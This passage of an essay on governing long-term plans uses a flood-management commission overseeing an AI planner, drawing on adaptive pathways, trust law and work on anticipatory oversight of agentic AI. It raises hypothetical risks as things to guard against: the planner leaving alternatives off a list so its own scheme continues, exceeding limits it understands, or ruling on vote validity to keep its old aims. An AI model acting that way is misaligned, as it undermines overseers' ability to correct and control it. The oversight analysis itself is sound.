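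False alarms further reduce the value of being able to stop a scheme. When overseers recognise 70% of failures, the stoppable version loses its advantage if they also stop more than about 18% of the schemes that would have worked.

### Adaptive pathways

Stopping is a crude response when the commission could switch to something else. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which they illustrated with water management in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure will no longer meet its goal, and which other measures could replace it. They draw the result like a metro map, with a line for each measure and stations where the government can switch to another.

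The limits on the map are conditions, such as a sea level, and their dates depend on how fast the world changes. A map for the delta might include these measures:

| Measure | Works until the sea has risen by | Time needed to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| First barriers | 50 cm | Already built |
| Higher barriers | 100 cm | 15 years |
| Moving people inland | No limit | 25 years |

If the sea rises by half a centimetre a year, the first barriers last a century. At one centimetre a year, they last 50 years. The commission has to start on the higher barriers early enough to finish them in time, so the trigger depends on the rise so far, L, and the current yearly rise, r:

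L + 15r ≥ 50

If the sea rises one centimetre a year, work should start when it has risen by 35 centimetres, but at one and a half centimetres a year, work should start at 27.5. If the rate jumps from one to one and a half when the sea has already risen by 30 centimetres, work should already have started by the time the commission learns of the change. The commission therefore needs a margin, as well as several years of readings to tell a lasting change from a few years of unusually fast rise.

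Triggers like the ones the commission attached to the planner's contingency promise can start each measure, but the map also shows what has to happen beforehand. Higher barriers need a wider base, so if houses fill the strip of land behind the first barriers, the option shown by the second line on the map will be lost without anyone having decided against it. The commission therefore has to keep the strip empty for decades, even though it may never build the higher barriers.

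London plans for flooding in a similar way. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, ties its measures to indicators such as sea level and the condition of the defences. After the plan's first full review, the Environment Agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. This is some evidence that officials will change a long plan when the measurements change. But the evidence covers only the first decade of a plan that runs to the end of the century, and nobody has yet had to give up a district because a trigger was reached.

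### When stopping makes things worse

Some plans bring no benefit unless they are completed. A ring of ten barrier sections keeps out no water if one is missing, so a commissioner who cancels the last section saves a tenth of the cost but loses all the benefit. Frequent reviews make it more likely that a good plan will be cancelled partway. If a good plan has a 10% chance of being cancelled at each of the nine reviews after it starts, it has a 39% chance of surviving them all.

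The right to stop the plan can also change how other people behave. A farmer who expects the next commissioner to cancel the resettlement may refuse to move, and a contractor may charge more for work that could end in year 12.

The commission can reduce these costs by choosing its stopping points carefully. It could finish the ring around one town before starting the next, so that whatever has been built by the time of a review is useful by itself. This may cost more than building all the foundations first. A planner that says its scheme can't be divided this way is asking for the kind of blind commitment that Barak and Edelman warned about. It should have to show why no smaller version would be useful.

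Reviewers can also fail in the opposite way, by approving a series of stages that nobody would have accepted as a whole, as happened with the steps in OpenAI's July 2026 report. In a scheme like the delta's, the danger is greatest when each stage removes an alternative. One commissioner might sell the reservoir site, the next might let houses fill the strip behind the barriers, and a third might close the school that trains pump engineers. Each saving would be small and sensible, but by year 40 there would be no alternative to continuing with the planner's scheme.

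To prevent this, each proposal could come with a list of the alternatives that existed in year 1, those that still exist, and those that the next stage would remove. The commission's staff should keep the list, because a planner could help its own plan continue by leaving alternatives off.

### What to settle before the planner starts

The commission can't supervise every pumping decision, and a review every ten years will miss many of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that approving an agent's actions one at a time defeats the purpose of using an agent, while checking the overall pattern afterwards can be too late to prevent harm.

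They propose that overseers do more of their work before the agent acts. The overseer writes what they call a normative agenda, made up of rules, constraints, values and conditions for asking a human. The agent then works within it. Afterwards, the overseer inspects what happened and revises the agenda. In the delta, it might include the following:

| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Set pumping rates from the commission's own gauges |
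| Constraint | Move no village without a vote of the commission |
| Value | Put people's safety before farmland |
| Condition for asking a human | Stop and ask if two gauges differ by more than 10 cm |

Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include the reasons furthest from any single action. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its owner's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. The delta planner might likewise respond to every change in the water table but no longer take into account that the recharge was meant to stop the old town from sinking.

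A human manager can explain such purposes in conversation and ask whether an employee sees why they matter. Baum and colleagues point out that talking to an AI agent doesn't guarantee that its underlying tendencies will change, so its overseers have to write the reasons down. Later commissioners need the reasons too, because a limit of 50 cubic metres an hour looks arbitrary in year 40 unless the agenda records which foundations it protects and what evidence would justify lifting it.

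They also describe four points at which this kind of oversight can fail. In the delta, the agenda might leave out salt in the wells (specification), or the planner might treat "farmland" as any dry ground (translation). The planner might understand a limit and exceed it anyway (compliance), or the commissioner might read the logs and miss what the planner did (inspection). If the commission knew which of these had happened, it could decide whether to rewrite the agenda, replace the planner or retrain its own staff.

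On this account, whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. In the running example, a research leader writes the agenda for the AI agent that handles her letters, and she is still there to inspect the results. The delta's first commissioner, however, will be dead by year 80. A rule could require each new commissioner to formally adopt the agenda, or change it, within a year of taking office, so that someone alive is always answerable for it. But a commissioner who signs without understanding the agenda would provide only the illusion of control, a risk that Baum and colleagues also discuss.

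### How far can one generation bind the next?

Commissioners may also change the agenda because they want different things than the founders did. In year 60 they might care more about wetlands than farmland, and the founders' careful reasons would then support a goal nobody in office shares.

Courts have long faced a similar question about property. Rich families wanted to decide who would own their land generations later, and English judges limited how far ahead they could do so. Under the traditional rule, a future gift is valid only if it is certain either to take effect or to fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was arranged. England now sets a fixed limit of 125 years for most new private trusts. Some American states, including South Dakota, allow such trusts to last forever.

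Charitable trusts can usually last forever too, but courts can redirect the money if the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young married craftsmen over 200 years. As apprenticeships declined, fewer borrowers met his conditions, and the managers put much of the money into other investments. The two funds still held about $6.5 million in 1990, though his lending plan had not lasted as well.

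The delta's founders could copy parts of these rules. A ban on changing the barrier design could expire after 21 years unless a later commission renews it. The purpose of keeping people safe could last longer, because it leaves successors free to choose the means. Promises to people who have already given something up deserve the strongest protection. If a village moved in year 12 in return for land and a water supply, a commissioner in year 60 shouldn't be able to cut off its water because her priorities have changed.

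The planner needs to know whose wishes count when the generations disagree. If it holds to the aims of year 1, it may work against an elected government that wants wetlands, but if it obeys whoever is in office, it would help a corrupt commission take the villagers' water. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every change except those that come through an approved source, such as a democratic vote. The founders could require two public votes, by two different commissioners, before the scheme's purpose changes. Between the votes, the planner would keep the pumps running and do nothing that would make the current or the proposed purpose impossible. The courts and the commission would have to apply this rule, because a planner that judged for itself whether a vote was valid could keep its old aims indefinitely.
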